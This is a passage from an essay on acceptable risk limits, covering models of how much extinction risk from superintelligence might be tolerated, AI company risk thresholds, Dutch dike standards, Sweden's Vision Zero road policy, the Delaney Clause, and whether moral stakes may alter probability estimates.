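Caring more about the future can therefore raise or lower the limit. For infinite consumption with γ at 2, Jones reduces the discount rate so that later years count for more. The acceptable risk then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without medical progress, because the future that could be lost is worth more. If medical progress lengthens lives, the acceptable risk instead rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because the added years are also worth more.

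Jones does not recommend any of these figures. His models leave out the option of delaying AI until it is safer. They also treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and he notes that people who consider extinction worse may want stricter limits. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* separately finds that risks of "a few percent" could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

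### Bostrom's 97%

About 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, ordinary causes kill 160 million people, Aaronson's expected toll, in just over two and a half years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that people who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette forget these deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

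In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live about another 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone is *x*, building it increases life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

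The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on valuing the thousandth extra year as much as the first. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide whether they live twice as long or die immediately, so he also considers preferences under which each added year is worth slightly less than the one before. With the value he takes from health economics, this lowers the limit only from 97% to about 93%. Discounting future years lowers it much more. At 3% a year, his medium rate, 40 more years are worth about 18 years now and 1,400 more years only about 33 (assuming a constant risk of death each year), which reduces the limit to about 44%.

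Counting future generations could change the answer even more. Suppose humanity could wait and build the same technology safely after everyone now alive has died. Waiting would deprive those eight billion people of long lives. If humanity went extinct instead, another 10¹⁶ people who might have lived later would also lose equally long lives. If each future life counted as much as ours, the highest acceptable risk of building the technology now would be about eight billion divided by 10¹⁶, or less than one in a million.

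Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist. In a foreword to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that the best timing overall also depends on other important factors. He also does not recommend launching at a risk of 97% if waiting could make the technology safer. In his later models, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In many of them, the best course is to reach the required capability quickly and then pause briefly, because developers can learn most about safety when they can study the real system.

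Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's support for moving fast "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The surgery comparison is also imperfect, because a patient chooses to risk only her own life, whereas a failed launch would also kill people who had refused the risk.

### Limits in AI policy

No AI company has to follow any of these figures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, June 2024) reported that companies did not appear to have clear limits on how likely and how severe a harm they would accept. Some instead had capability thresholds, under which they would add safeguards once a model could do certain dangerous things. That year 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risks, but the agreement let them use capabilities rather than probabilities. Under the EU's AI Act, risk measures should take severity and probability into account,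 which a regulator could require without setting a number. At least one company, OpenAI, has revised its framework since the paper first appeared, so the paper cannot show whether any company's framework or the EU code of practice in force in 2026 sets a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe.

Other industries do set numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million a year. Between such limits, companies in many industries must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

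Koessler and colleagues describe three ways to choose a limit. Regulators can base it on the risks people already accept in everyday life, copy another industry's limit, or compare costs and benefits as van Dantzig did. Most regulators seem to have copied another industry. Maritime regulators did compare costs and benefits, but they used aviation's figure for the benefit needed to outweigh one death, and they measured benefits by company revenue. For AI, revenue could miss much of the value of new scientific knowledge.

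Copying existing limits gives very uncertain results for extinction. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, these limits range from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. Reducing them in proportion to the number of deaths gives limits of about one in 10¹³ to one in 10¹⁸ a year for eight billion deaths. Kent's limit of one in 10¹⁵ falls within this range, as does one a hundred times looser.

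A company could use such a limit to set its capability thresholds. Suppose the limit for a biological catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year, and experts expect five groups a year to attempt an attack. Each group's chance of success should then be at most about 1 in 50,000. The company would have to add safeguards before releasing a model that raised the chance above that level.

Whoever sets the limit also has to decide which dangers and what period it covers. American space regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI company with separate limits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control would likewise permit a total risk higher than any one of those limits. If it counted only harm within a year of release, it would leave out harm from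 a weapon that took three years to build.

Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates for AI are still too unreliable for a numerical limit to determine decisions alone, so they recommend treating it as one consideration among several. That is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it gives up the main advantage of a limit, because a company could exceed the permitted risk if it thought the benefits were large enough. The result would be much like ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

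### Whose values go into the calculation

The proposed limits on extinction risk differ enormously. The last column of the table shows how many deaths each limit would permit on average in a population of eight billion, not counting future generations.

| Basis of the limit | Permitted probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation rules, counting future generations | 1 in 10²² a year | Less than a trillionth a year |
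| Radiation rules, counting people now alive | 1 in 10¹⁵ a year | 0.000008 a year |
| Comparison with asteroids | 1 in a billion a year | 8 a year |
| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million for one test | 24,000 |
| Aaronson's judgement | 2% for the development of AI | 160 million |
| Faster growth and longer lives, γ at 2 | 29% once | 2.3 billion |
| Life expectancy of people now alive | 97% once | 7.8 billion |

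The limits differ mainly because their proposers disagree about how much to count future people and whether benefits can make up for a risk of extinction, so better evidence about the danger would not remove most of the differences. Someone who already wants to build AI quickly, or to stop it, can probably find reasonable-looking values that support that choice.

Disagreements about values also affect the height of a dike, but much less. When van Dantzig combined the most cautious reasonable figure for every quantity, he got a dike of 6.73 metres. More moderate combinations gave about 6 metres. If one councillor thinks a flood would be ten times as bad as another does, the heights they prefer will differ by one metre. They can build the extra metre for 10 million guilders without settling who is right.

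This compromise is possible because each extra metre of height makes the dike ten times safer. Nobody knows how much the risk from AI would fall with each extra year or billion dollars spent on safety. If it fell as steeply as flood risk does with dike height, people with very different values could agree on a strict limit, because meeting it would take little extra time or money. If spending more on AI safety hardly reduces the risk, they can't avoid the disagreement this way. Kent thinks more theoretical work and cautious trial runs could almost certainly have lowered the upper bound on the collider's risk a great deal, though he accepts that stricter limits might delay or prevent some experiments.

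They would then have to decide whose values count. In Jones's models, poor people should be more willing to gamble than the rich, because they gain more from extra consumption. Bostrom notes that the old and the sick have more reason than the young to want superintelligence soon. An average would hide these conflicts, and any single limit would be too strict for some and too lax for others.

The people with the most expertise may also have an interest in the result. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) reports that Richard Posner, an American judge, worried that the physicists who assessed the Brookhaven collider wanted the experiments to go ahead. He proposed a federal board with the power to forbid research that created an undue risk to human survival. Kent suggests agreeing on a limit well before anyone plans an experiment, and involving experts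 who have no stake in the experiment. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set limits for AI. A regulator can be biased or mistaken, but it can publish the values it used so that the public can check whether those values support the limit.

We can do this roughly for the Dutch dikes. With the earlier round figures for cost, interest and height, a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year would be right if a flood cost about 1.3 billion guilders. A resident who thought a flood would cost 10 billion could ask the government which of the figures it disputed.

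## Zero as a goal that may never be reached

In October 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term goal is that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in traffic crashes. Parliament refused to set an acceptable rate of these casualties, unlike a government that builds dikes to a standard of 1 in 10,000 a year and so accepts some risk of flooding. About 540 people a year were dying on Swedish roads at the time, and parliament gave no date for reaching zero.

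### From blaming drivers to redesigning roads

*Vision Zero 20 years* (Lindberg, 2017), a celebratory history published by a Swedish engineering firm, traces the policy to a crash in 1995. A car skidded on a wet motorway in southern Stockholm and its roof hit the concrete foundation of a lamp post, killing five young people. Claes Tingvall, the new traffic safety director at the Swedish Road Administration, asked the regional director about the crash. The regional director blamed the driver, so he planned to put an identical foundation in the same place. When a minister asked Tingvall that year what goal Sweden should have, he said zero deaths. His director-general told him that a safety director who said such things would not be there long.

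The policy rests on a practical claim and on the moral claim that getting around never justifies deaths on the road. In 1999 Tingvall and the researcher Narelle Haworth wrote that life and health can never be exchanged for other benefits. The Road Administration had previously balanced safety against accessibility, the environment and its budget.

Vision Zero's practical claim is that people will always make mistakes. Accident investigators used to attribute about 95% of crashes to road users, and safety work consisted largely of telling people to drive better. But a crash has several causes, and physical ones, such as a concrete foundation, are easier to change than human nature. Vision Zero therefore gives the ultimate responsibility to "system designers", the people who build roads and vehicles. Drivers still have to obey the rules, but when they fail to, the designers should make sure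 that nobody dies. For example, roundabouts tend to produce more crashes than traffic lights, but cars go through them slowly, so fewer people die.

This responsibility is moral, not legal. *Ethics and road safety policy* (Elvebakk, 2005), a study of Norway's version, describes the policy as an attempt to redefine the road system as a place where the authorities are always acting and are morally responsible for the results. Sweden's government considered making system designers legally responsible too, but decided against it. A death on a Swedish road means that the country has fallen short of its goal, but not necessarily that the road's designers have broken the law.

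### What happened to the deaths

Because the goal has no deadline, Sweden has set interim targets that do.

| Interim target | Deadline | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| At most 270 a year | 2007 | 440 in 2005, and still 319 in 2011 |
| At most 220 a year | 2020 | 204 in 2020 |
| At most 133 a year | 2030 | 203 in 2025 |

Sweden missed the first target badly and met the second, partly because the pandemic kept people at home. Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), the official statistics, reports 203 deaths in 2025, the lowest number since the Second World War. The statisticians have systematically excluded suicides since 2010, which makes recent figures look slightly better compared with older ones. The Swedish Transport Administration's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025) counts 21 suicides in traffic in 2024. Adding them would raise that year's deaths from 213 to 234, still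 far below 540.

The third target looks difficult to meet. Dagens PS's *WHO* (2026) reports that deaths have fallen by a little over 3% a year since 2011 and would have to fall by about 8% a year to reach 133 by 2030. A preliminary count shows 128 deaths from January to August 2026, 14% fewer than in the same months of 2025.

The figures can't show that Vision Zero caused the 60% fall in road deaths over 25 years, although Bike.se's *Färre döda i vägtrafiken* calls the fall a direct result of the policy. According to Lindberg's own book, the death rate had been falling since the 1960s even though traffic was growing, and the foreword says nobody knows exactly how many lives the policy has saved. Cars also became safer in countries that never adopted a zero goal.

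Norway adopted the same goal at the start of the century. Its road deaths rose from 87 in 2024 to 111 in 2025, according to preliminary figures in Teknisk Ukeblad's *111 døde på norske veier i fjor* (2026). The rise isn't strong evidence against the policy, because Norway and Sweden still had the lowest death rates in Europe that year. ERR's *Eesti oli liiklussurmade suhtarvult mullu Euroopa kõige ohutumate riikide seas* (2026) reports 19 deaths per million people in each country, against an average of 43 for the countries compared. But countries that already take road safety seriously are probably more likely to adopt a zero goal, so the goal may not have caused their low death rates.

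The evidence for particular measures is better. In 1998 the Road Administration put a barrier down the middle of a stretch of the E4 motorway route where 21 people had died in eight years. The road had two lanes in one direction and one in the other, alternating so that drivers could still overtake. In an opinion poll, only 0.3% of Swedes thought such roads sounded like a good idea. Sweden now has about 4,000 kilometres of them, and Lindberg reports an estimate that they save around 100 lives a year by preventing head-on collisions. It is less clear whether Sweden would have built them without Vision Zero. The idea for such roads dates from 1934, and the main source for the claim that Vision Zero made the difference is Tingvall, who proposed both the roads and the goal.

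### Four tests of a rational goal

It may be rational to aim at something nobody expects to achieve. The Swedish philosophers Karin Edvardsson Björnberg and Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2005 that people set a goal because they think having it will help bring about what they want. A rational goal therefore has to guide or motivate action, so it should be precise, evaluable, approachable and motivating. Rosencrantz (2006) applied these tests to Vision Zero in *Rational policy goals*.

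A precise goal specifies a direction, how far to go, and a deadline. Vision Zero specifies the first two but has no deadline. Rosencrantz saw a danger in this, because a government that misses an interim target can always replace it with an easier one, and it will never be too late to reach zero. Later targets have been stricter on paper, but the original aim of 270 deaths by 2007 fell years behind schedule.

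A goal is evaluable if people can tell how close they are to it. Officials can count deaths, but Vision Zero also covers serious injuries, and it has no rule for how many injuries matter as much as one death. When Rosencrantz was writing, deaths had fallen since 1997 but serious injuries had not, so it was unclear how much progress Sweden had made. In 2025 both fell, with serious injuries dropping from 1,597 to 1,529.

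Chance also affects the counts. If the underlying risk didn't change and deaths happened independently of one another, two yearly totals of around 200 would still differ by 10 or more about six times in ten, so the drop from 213 to 203 is little evidence that the risk fell. Chance would produce a difference as large as Norway's, between 87 and 111, about one time in ten. The fall from 540 is much too large to be explained by chance.

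Vision Zero passes the test of approachability most easily, because a goal can be approachable without being achievable. If Swedish road deaths keep falling by about 3% a year, they will reach one a year around 2190. At 8% a year, they would reach that level in the late 2080s. A steady percentage fall never reaches zero, but fewer people die each year.

The last test is whether the goal motivates people, which Rosencrantz left open. Psychologists have found that harder goals usually draw more effort, up to the point where people give up. In interviews with 20 Swedish local politicians in 2005, most called Vision Zero important but unrealistic. Some thought it meaningless to have a goal they could not reach, and others thought no other goal was morally acceptable. Studies of road safety targets are more encouraging. The Norwegian economist Rune Elvik found that in the 1980s the counties with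 highly ambitious numerical targets improved most, and a later study of 14 countries found that deaths fell after governments set such targets. But those targets were numbers that a government might reach by a certain year, so the studies are better evidence for Sweden's interim targets than for the goal of zero.

Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007) conclude in *Vision Zero* that the goal is not irrational. That conclusion seems right but modest. A goal of 50 deaths a year would be just as precise, easier to reach, and perhaps as motivating. The four tests don't favour zero over 50, so anyone who insists on zero has to rely on the moral claim.

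### Objections to impossible goals

In *Utopian Goals*, Edvardsson Björnberg (2008) considers four objections to goals that may never be reached: that they are too imprecise, too far-reaching to guide action, counterproductive, and morally objectionable. She cautiously defends such goals against all four.

Interim targets remove most of the imprecision in a goal of zero. Whether the goal is too far-reaching depends on how much people gain by getting partway. Halving road deaths is worth doing even if they never halve again. With disease eradication, however, much of the benefit comes at the end. Countries could stop vaccinating against smallpox once it was gone, but not if a few cases a year had remained. Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues (2023), in *The Vision Zero Handbook*, include disease eradication, fire safety, suicide prevention and waste among their examples of zero goals.

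The criticism that zero goals are counterproductive comes mainly from workplace safety. The safety writer Robert Long argued in 2012 that "zero harm" policies in mining and construction prime workers for failure and make them cynical. Such policies can also lead people to hide accidents, though road deaths in Sweden are harder to hide. Defenders of Vision Zero, Sweden's road safety policy, reply that critics haven't shown any of these effects in road safety. They also cite the fall in road deaths, but this is evidence against the criticism only if the policy caused the fall.

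Elvebakk objects to the goal of zero on moral grounds. Society accepts deaths from skiing, fishing and swimming because people choose those risks, and she thinks driving belongs partly in the same private sphere. Her argument is weak when applied to roads, because few people who walk to a bus stop are choosing to take a risk. Of the 203 people killed on Swedish roads in 2025, 95 were outside a car, lorry or bus, including all nine of the children killed.

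Her other point, which is harder to answer, is that wanting to reduce deaths as much as possible differs little from wanting to eradicate them, since either way one can only do one's best. Defenders of Vision Zero compare it with the law on manslaughter. Police forces have budgets, they argue, but don't aim for the economically optimal number of manslaughters. They set the goal at zero and regard any compromises they then make as temporary. But a good cost-benefit analyst also revises the answer when safety becomes cheaper, as van Dantzig's formula for dikes does. The difference is that Vision Zero gives people a reason to look for cheaper methods.

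A goal that nobody wants to oppose can also be used to justify measures that do little to achieve it. New York adopted Vision Zero in 2014. In 2017, the city's police confiscated more than 900 electric bicycles, mostly from immigrant delivery workers, according to the researcher Do Lee. He found little evidence that these bicycles were causing serious injuries.

### Could saving lives on the road cost lives elsewhere?

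In 1999, Elvik made the best-known economic objection to a goal of zero. He argued that eliminating one cause of death may take so much money away from controlling the others that total deaths rise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that preventing the last 20 road deaths a year would cost 10 billion kronor a year, or 500 million for each life. If hospitals could save a life for 5 million, the same amount would save 2,000 patients. A government that cared only about saving lives would spend the money on hospitals.

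Elvik supported his argument by noting that richer people live longer, so if safety measures make a country poorer, more of its people will die of other causes. Critics reply that money spent on barriers isn't lost to the economy, because people are paid to make them, and that nobody fully understands why richer societies live longer. Longevity is also associated with income equality. These are good reasons to distrust any exact figure for deaths caused by regulation, but they don't refute the simpler version of the argument, about hospitals, which requires only that money spent on one thing can't also be spent on another.

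Elvik's objection has so far had limited force in Sweden, at least for the barriers. Lindberg puts their cost at 2,000 to 5,000 kronor per metre, or 8 to 20 billion for 4,000 kilometres. If they save 100 lives a year for 30 years, each life saved costs roughly 3 to 7 million kronor, excluding interest and maintenance. Full motorways that saved the same number of people would cost 27 to 120 million per life. The objection will get stronger as Sweden runs out of cheap measures and only deaths that are hard to prevent remain. If zero is a goal rather than a binding rule, the government can then keep it and still decide that a particular year's money would do more good in hospitals.

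### When zero is the law

In 1958 the US Congress applied a zero standard to cancer risk from food additives. The Delaney Clause barred regulators from approving any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose and however useful the additive.

An advantage of this rule was that officials didn't have to estimate the size of a risk. Another was that food companies could usually comply by using a substitute. But the rule's effect depended on what laboratories could detect. In the 1950s chemists typically measured residues in parts per million. Within a few decades they could detect parts per billion and sometimes parts per trillion, a millionth of the earlier amount. Scientists also tested many more chemicals on animals, often at very high doses. Regulators now found carcinogens in food that their predecessors would have missed, so the same rule prohibited more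 and more, even though the food was not necessarily more dangerous.

The Food and Drug Administration tried to exempt very small risks. In 1986 it approved a dye called Orange No. 17, even though the dye caused cancer in animals and a similar clause covered colourings. The agency estimated the lifetime risk to a user at no more than one in 19 billion, or at most about 0.013 cancers in total if all 240 million Americans of the time had used the dye. An appeals court rejected the exemption in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987).

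The Environmental Protection Agency had the same trouble with pesticides. The law treated residues as additives if they became concentrated in processed food, as they can when grapes are dried into raisins, but for raw food it let the agency weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits. In 1987 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences warned that the clause could keep out a new pesticide with a very slight cancer risk while farmers went on using older, more dangerous ones. In 1988 the agency decided to disregard lifetime cancer risks below about one in a million, and on that basis it kept allowing four pesticides that it accepted caused cancer in animals.

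In *Les v. Reilly* (1992) a federal appeals court ruled that it could not exempt negligible risks, because Congress had written the prohibition without such an exemption and only Congress could add one. The judges therefore didn't have to decide whether the exemption was a good idea. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" that people's total exposure would do no harm. For carcinogens, regulators have generally read this as a lifetime risk of around one in a million.

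The original rule still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 because high doses had caused cancer in male rats, though it said the dye does not cause cancer in humans by the same mechanism.

If Swedish officials found a better way of counting road deaths, the total might rise, but they wouldn't have to close any roads. When the country missed its target for 2007, it set another. By contrast, a company whose additive was found to cause cancer had no second chance, and for 38 years regulators could not make an exception even if they thought the danger was trivial.

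### A goal of zero for extinction

Zero risk of human extinction can be a goal, even though it can't sensibly be a condition on every act because of the paralysis problem. The goal is approachable, since the chance of catastrophe can fall by degrees, and a fall from 10% to 5% is worthwhile even if the chance never reaches zero. Some of Tingvall's thinking also applies here. A laboratory that works with dangerous viruses should not depend on its staff never making a mistake, and its designers should bear much of the responsibility if one mistake is enough to let a virus out.

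Evaluating progress is much harder. Suppose a country's road policy halves the risk of dying, from 200 expected deaths a year to 100. The change would almost certainly be visible in one year's count. Now suppose a policy halves the yearly risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of surviving 20 years rises from about 82% to about 90%, so survival is the most likely outcome with or without the policy. Because survival is only about 1.1 times as likely with the policy, it would be very weak evidence that the policy had worked.

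Sweden could also learn from each crash, for example by asking why the concrete was there after five people died at the lamp post. No one would be left to learn from an extinction, so people have to learn from near misses and smaller disasters. These can mislead, because a count of small accidents is useful only if they share causes with the large one. A nuclear power station with non-slip floors and careful welders may have an excellent accident record and still be at risk of a meltdown, because preventing falls doesn't keep the reactor cool.

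Slow progress is also more dangerous with extinction than with road deaths. If Sweden misses a target, it loses more people than it should have but can try again, which is impossible after extinction. Small yearly risks of extinction also add up. If the yearly risk started at 1% and fell by 3% a year, roughly the rate at which Swedish road deaths have been falling, it would approach zero, but the chance of extinction at some point would still be about 28%. If it fell by 8% a year, the chance would be about 12%. Sweden's interim targets for road deaths apply only to the final year of each period, but an interim target for extinction should limit the total risk over the whole period.

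A binding rule requiring zero risk would have the same problems as the Delaney Clause, but worse. If a law banned any laboratory work found to carry some chance of causing a catastrophe, it would become stricter as analysis improved, because a careful enough analyst can nearly always describe some way for things to go wrong. Regulators would soon ask for an exemption, but they would have no equivalent of the animal tests used to justify exemptions for food additives. Legislators could avoid this by banning a particular kind of experiment or by writing a small permitted probability into the law.

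A government that treats zero only as a goal still needs a way to measure its progress. It could count escapes of less dangerous viruses, which happen often enough to compare one period with another, and set interim targets for them. But someone would have to estimate how much reducing those escapes lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

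## Whether moral stakes may alter an estimate, and whether they do

Suppose Ruth studies dangerous viruses, and her evidence supports a 10% probability that one of them will cause human extinction this century. She estimates the probability at zero because she feels strongly that extinction must not happen. Scoring rules would penalise her, but she might answer that accuracy isn't all that matters when billions of lives are at stake. Several philosophers agree that moral stakes can affect what a person should believe. But most of their arguments would give Ruth reason to be more cautious, and don't support her estimate of zero.

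### How sure is sure enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't keep ethics out of their work. They must accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, before accepting either claim, we should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

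Let *p* be the probability that a product is faulty, *L* the loss if the company sells a faulty one, and *c* the cost of a further test that would reveal any fault. Skipping the test has an expected cost of *pL*, so the company should skip it only if *p* is less than *c*/*L*. If the loss from faulty buckles would be 20 times the cost of the test, the company can skip it when *p* is below 5%. If the loss from a poisonous drug would be a million times the cost of the test, *p* has to be below one in a million. The same 1% chance of a fault is therefore low enough for the buckles and far too high for the drug.

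By this reasoning, Ruth should demand very strong evidence before she accepts that humanity is safe from viruses. The importance of human survival belongs in L, but because her estimate of *p* is zero, *p*L is zero however large L is. She would therefore have no reason to spend anything on preventing the outcome she most wants to prevent.

Rudner wondered how high a probability of safety the Manhattan Project scientists had required before they set off the first atomic bomb, and whether they had ever framed the question that way. Kent's later enquiries about Compton's figure of three in a million suggest that they never settled on a number.

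### Reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should say how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do about it. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be surer that the batch is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. A scientist who declares the vaccine safe may endanger the children, while declaring it unsafe may deny the monkeys a vaccine that was good enough for them. But if she says, for instance, that there is a 0.1% chance of active virus, the doctor and the vet can both use the figure. People could use Ruth's estimate for many different decisions too, so she shouldn't change it to suit one of them.

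Rudner had foreseen this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.1%, so she has still had to decide that her evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is no more a scientist's job than accepting any others. His example of a bet helps to show how scientists could avoid it. Someone who will offer odds of up to 4 to 1 that the ice on a lake is thick enough for skating is about 80% confident that it is, whether or not she has accepted a hypothesis about how confident she should be.

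Jeffrey still considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. Another difficulty was that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how probable a given body of evidence makes a hypothesis. The lack of such a theory matters more for extinction than for vaccines, because there is no sample of extinctions to test as there is with a batch of vaccine.

Jeffrey seems to be right that people can have a degree of belief without making a moral judgement. Publishing one is different, because Ruth has to decide when to stop collecting evidence and whether to write "10%" or "5% to 20%". In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Suppose a minister asks an adviser to label every danger low, medium or high, where "low" means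 under 1%. If the adviser's evidence supports anything from 0.5% to 3%, either "low" or "medium" could be wrong, and she has to consider which error would be worse.

The same kind of judgement can change a number. Suppose an adviser thinks the right figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 1% to 11%, and that underestimating it by a percentage point would do nine times as much harm as overestimating it by a point. If she may give only one number, she minimises the expected harm by saying 10%, because the right figure is nine times as likely to be below 10% as above it. If the two errors were equally harmful, she would say 6%.

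If the minister doesn't know about this adjustment, he may add his own safety margin to the 10% and so allow for the same danger twice. Giving him the whole range would be better. The adjustment also can't justify Ruth's zero. Even if the adviser thought, as Huang does, that alarm is the greater harm, and treated overestimates as nine times as bad as underestimates, she would still say 2%.

### Demanding more evidence, or doing without it

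In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas recounts how philosophers tried to keep values out of the justification of scientific claims, and how several philosophers in the 1950s and 1960s saw that this could not completely succeed. In a 2000 article, she discussed research on dioxin, a toxic chemical. Three groups of pathologists examined slides of rat livers from the same experiment and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Calling a borderline slide cancerous may lead to needless regulation, while calling it healthy may leave people exposed to a poison. Pathologists make these choices before anyone calculates a probability, so Jeffrey's proposal doesn't remove them.

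Douglas thinks scientists may use values to decide how much evidence to demand, given the harm an error would do, but not in place of evidence. A tobacco company's scientist would be misusing values this way if he concluded that cigarettes were safe because his employer needed them to be.

Ruth is making the same mistake for a nobler reason. Her only basis is a conviction that viruses must not kill everyone, and she has no study showing that they are less dangerous than she thought.

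She could also reach a low number less openly, by accepting every reassuring study immediately and asking for three replications of every alarming one. Her estimate would fall towards zero, and she could claim that she had used her values only to set the standard of evidence. But her standards would be backwards. Mistaking a deadly virus for a harmless one could do far more damage than the reverse, so anyone who set standards by the harm an error could do would check the reassuring studies more carefully.

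### Moral encroachment

Some philosophers apply a similar idea to everyday beliefs. According to moral encroachment, moral stakes can affect whether a belief is justified even if the evidence stays the same. A common example involves the historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner at his club in Washington in 1995 when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Franklin was Black, and she took him for an attendant. If nearly every other Black man in the building had been an attendant, her belief would have been likely to be true, but many people feel that she should not have formed it on that basis.

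*Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2020) cites the philosophers Rima Basu and Renée Bolinger for the view that people can be justified in setting aside statistics about race or sex when they form beliefs about individuals. Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about. Bolinger emphasises the harm people suffer when others misjudge them by relying on a generalisation about their race. If such harm raises the amount of evidence a person needs, the woman at the club needed more than a statistic to justify her belief.

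Many of these arguments are about full belief, which means accepting a claim and relying on it, rather than degrees of confidence. Suppose people may ordinarily believe a claim when they are 90% sure of it, but need to be 99.99% sure if an error could be catastrophic. Ruth's evidence makes her 90% sure that no virus will wipe out humanity this century. That much confidence would be enough for her to believe that a shop is open, but here she has to treat the question as unsettled. The higher standard for belief doesn't change her credence in extinction, which is still 10%.

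The philosopher Sarah Moss extends moral encroachment to beliefs about probabilities. On her view, even the belief that Franklin was *probably* an attendant could fail to be knowledge, because the woman should have kept in mind that he might be an exception. If Moss is right, moral considerations can count against a credence, as Ruth might hope they do against her 10%. But a duty to keep exceptions in mind is a reason to be less certain, so it doesn't support an estimate of zero, which is as certain as an estimate can be.

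Moral encroachment on credences also faces a problem that does not arise for full belief. Ruth can suspend judgment about whether a catastrophe will happen, but her credences that it will and that it won't have to add up to 1. If she lowers her credence in extinction from 10% to zero, her credence in survival rises from 90% to 100%, and survival is the outcome she most needs to avoid taking for granted. She would also be counting the stakes twice, since L already represents them when she decides what to do.

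Georgi Gardiner and other critics doubt that moral stakes change what the evidence justifies. Gardiner thinks the beliefs in these examples are usually faulty because the believer has ignored or misread some of the evidence. Franklin told the woman that all the club's attendants were in uniform, and he was not, so her evidence did not support her belief in the first place. Such critics would say that Ruth's evidence supports 10% and that her feelings about extinction are not evidence.

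An estimate of the probability of extinction isn't about a particular person, so it can't insult anyone the way the woman insulted Franklin, though a step in the reasoning behind it could. Suppose Ruth's 10% partly reflects her suspicion that a colleague will steal samples, and she suspects him only because of statistics about people of his nationality. A defender of encroachment could say that she should not believe this of him. But the laboratory should still lock its freezers, whoever works there, and Ruth should still allow for the possibility that someone will steal samples.

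On a more radical view, the moral benefits of a belief can count directly in its favour and outweigh the evidence. Blaise Pascal argued for belief in God because of what a believer stood to gain, and the philosopher Sarah Stroud holds that friendship can require us to think better of a friend than the evidence suggests. This view could in principle justify Ruth's zero, if believing that the risk was zero did enough good. But people who believe there is no danger tend to stop taking precautions.

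Jeffrey's paper suggests a better approach for Ruth. He observes that arguments like Pascal's usually defend a commitment to act, not an intellectual belief. His example is Socrates, who thought the search for knowledge was worthwhile although he could not prove it would succeed. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the effort of looking for it, looking is worthwhile even if the chance of finding it is one in a thousand. In the same way, Ruth can devote her career to preventing extinction without persuading herself that it can't happen.

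### Statistics that people refuse to use

Psychologists have tested whether morality affects how ordinary people use and judge probabilities. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied "forbidden base rates", statistics that would improve a prediction but deeply offend a moral community.

In one experiment, 199 undergraduates read about an executive who was deciding whether to sell home insurance in six towns. In three towns, fire or burglary damaged 10% of houses a year, and in the other three, less than 1%. Some participants read nothing about race. Others learned that the riskier towns were 85% Black, and others that they were 85% white. The researchers had also used a questionnaire to divide participants into liberals, moderates and conservatives on racial issues.

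Liberals who read that the riskier towns were mostly Black supported charging the same price everywhere more than any other group did. They averaged 6.6 on a nine-point scale, while the other groups all averaged around 5 or lower. Liberals who read that the riskier towns were mostly white supported equal prices significantly less. The damage statistics were the same in every version.

The participants' reasons are more informative about Ruth's case. Liberals agreed more than the others that the company should not use the figures, whether or not they were true, but were no more likely to say that the figures were inaccurate. They objected to how the probability would be used rather than to its accuracy. This evidence is limited because the comparison involved only about 40 people and could have missed a modest difference.

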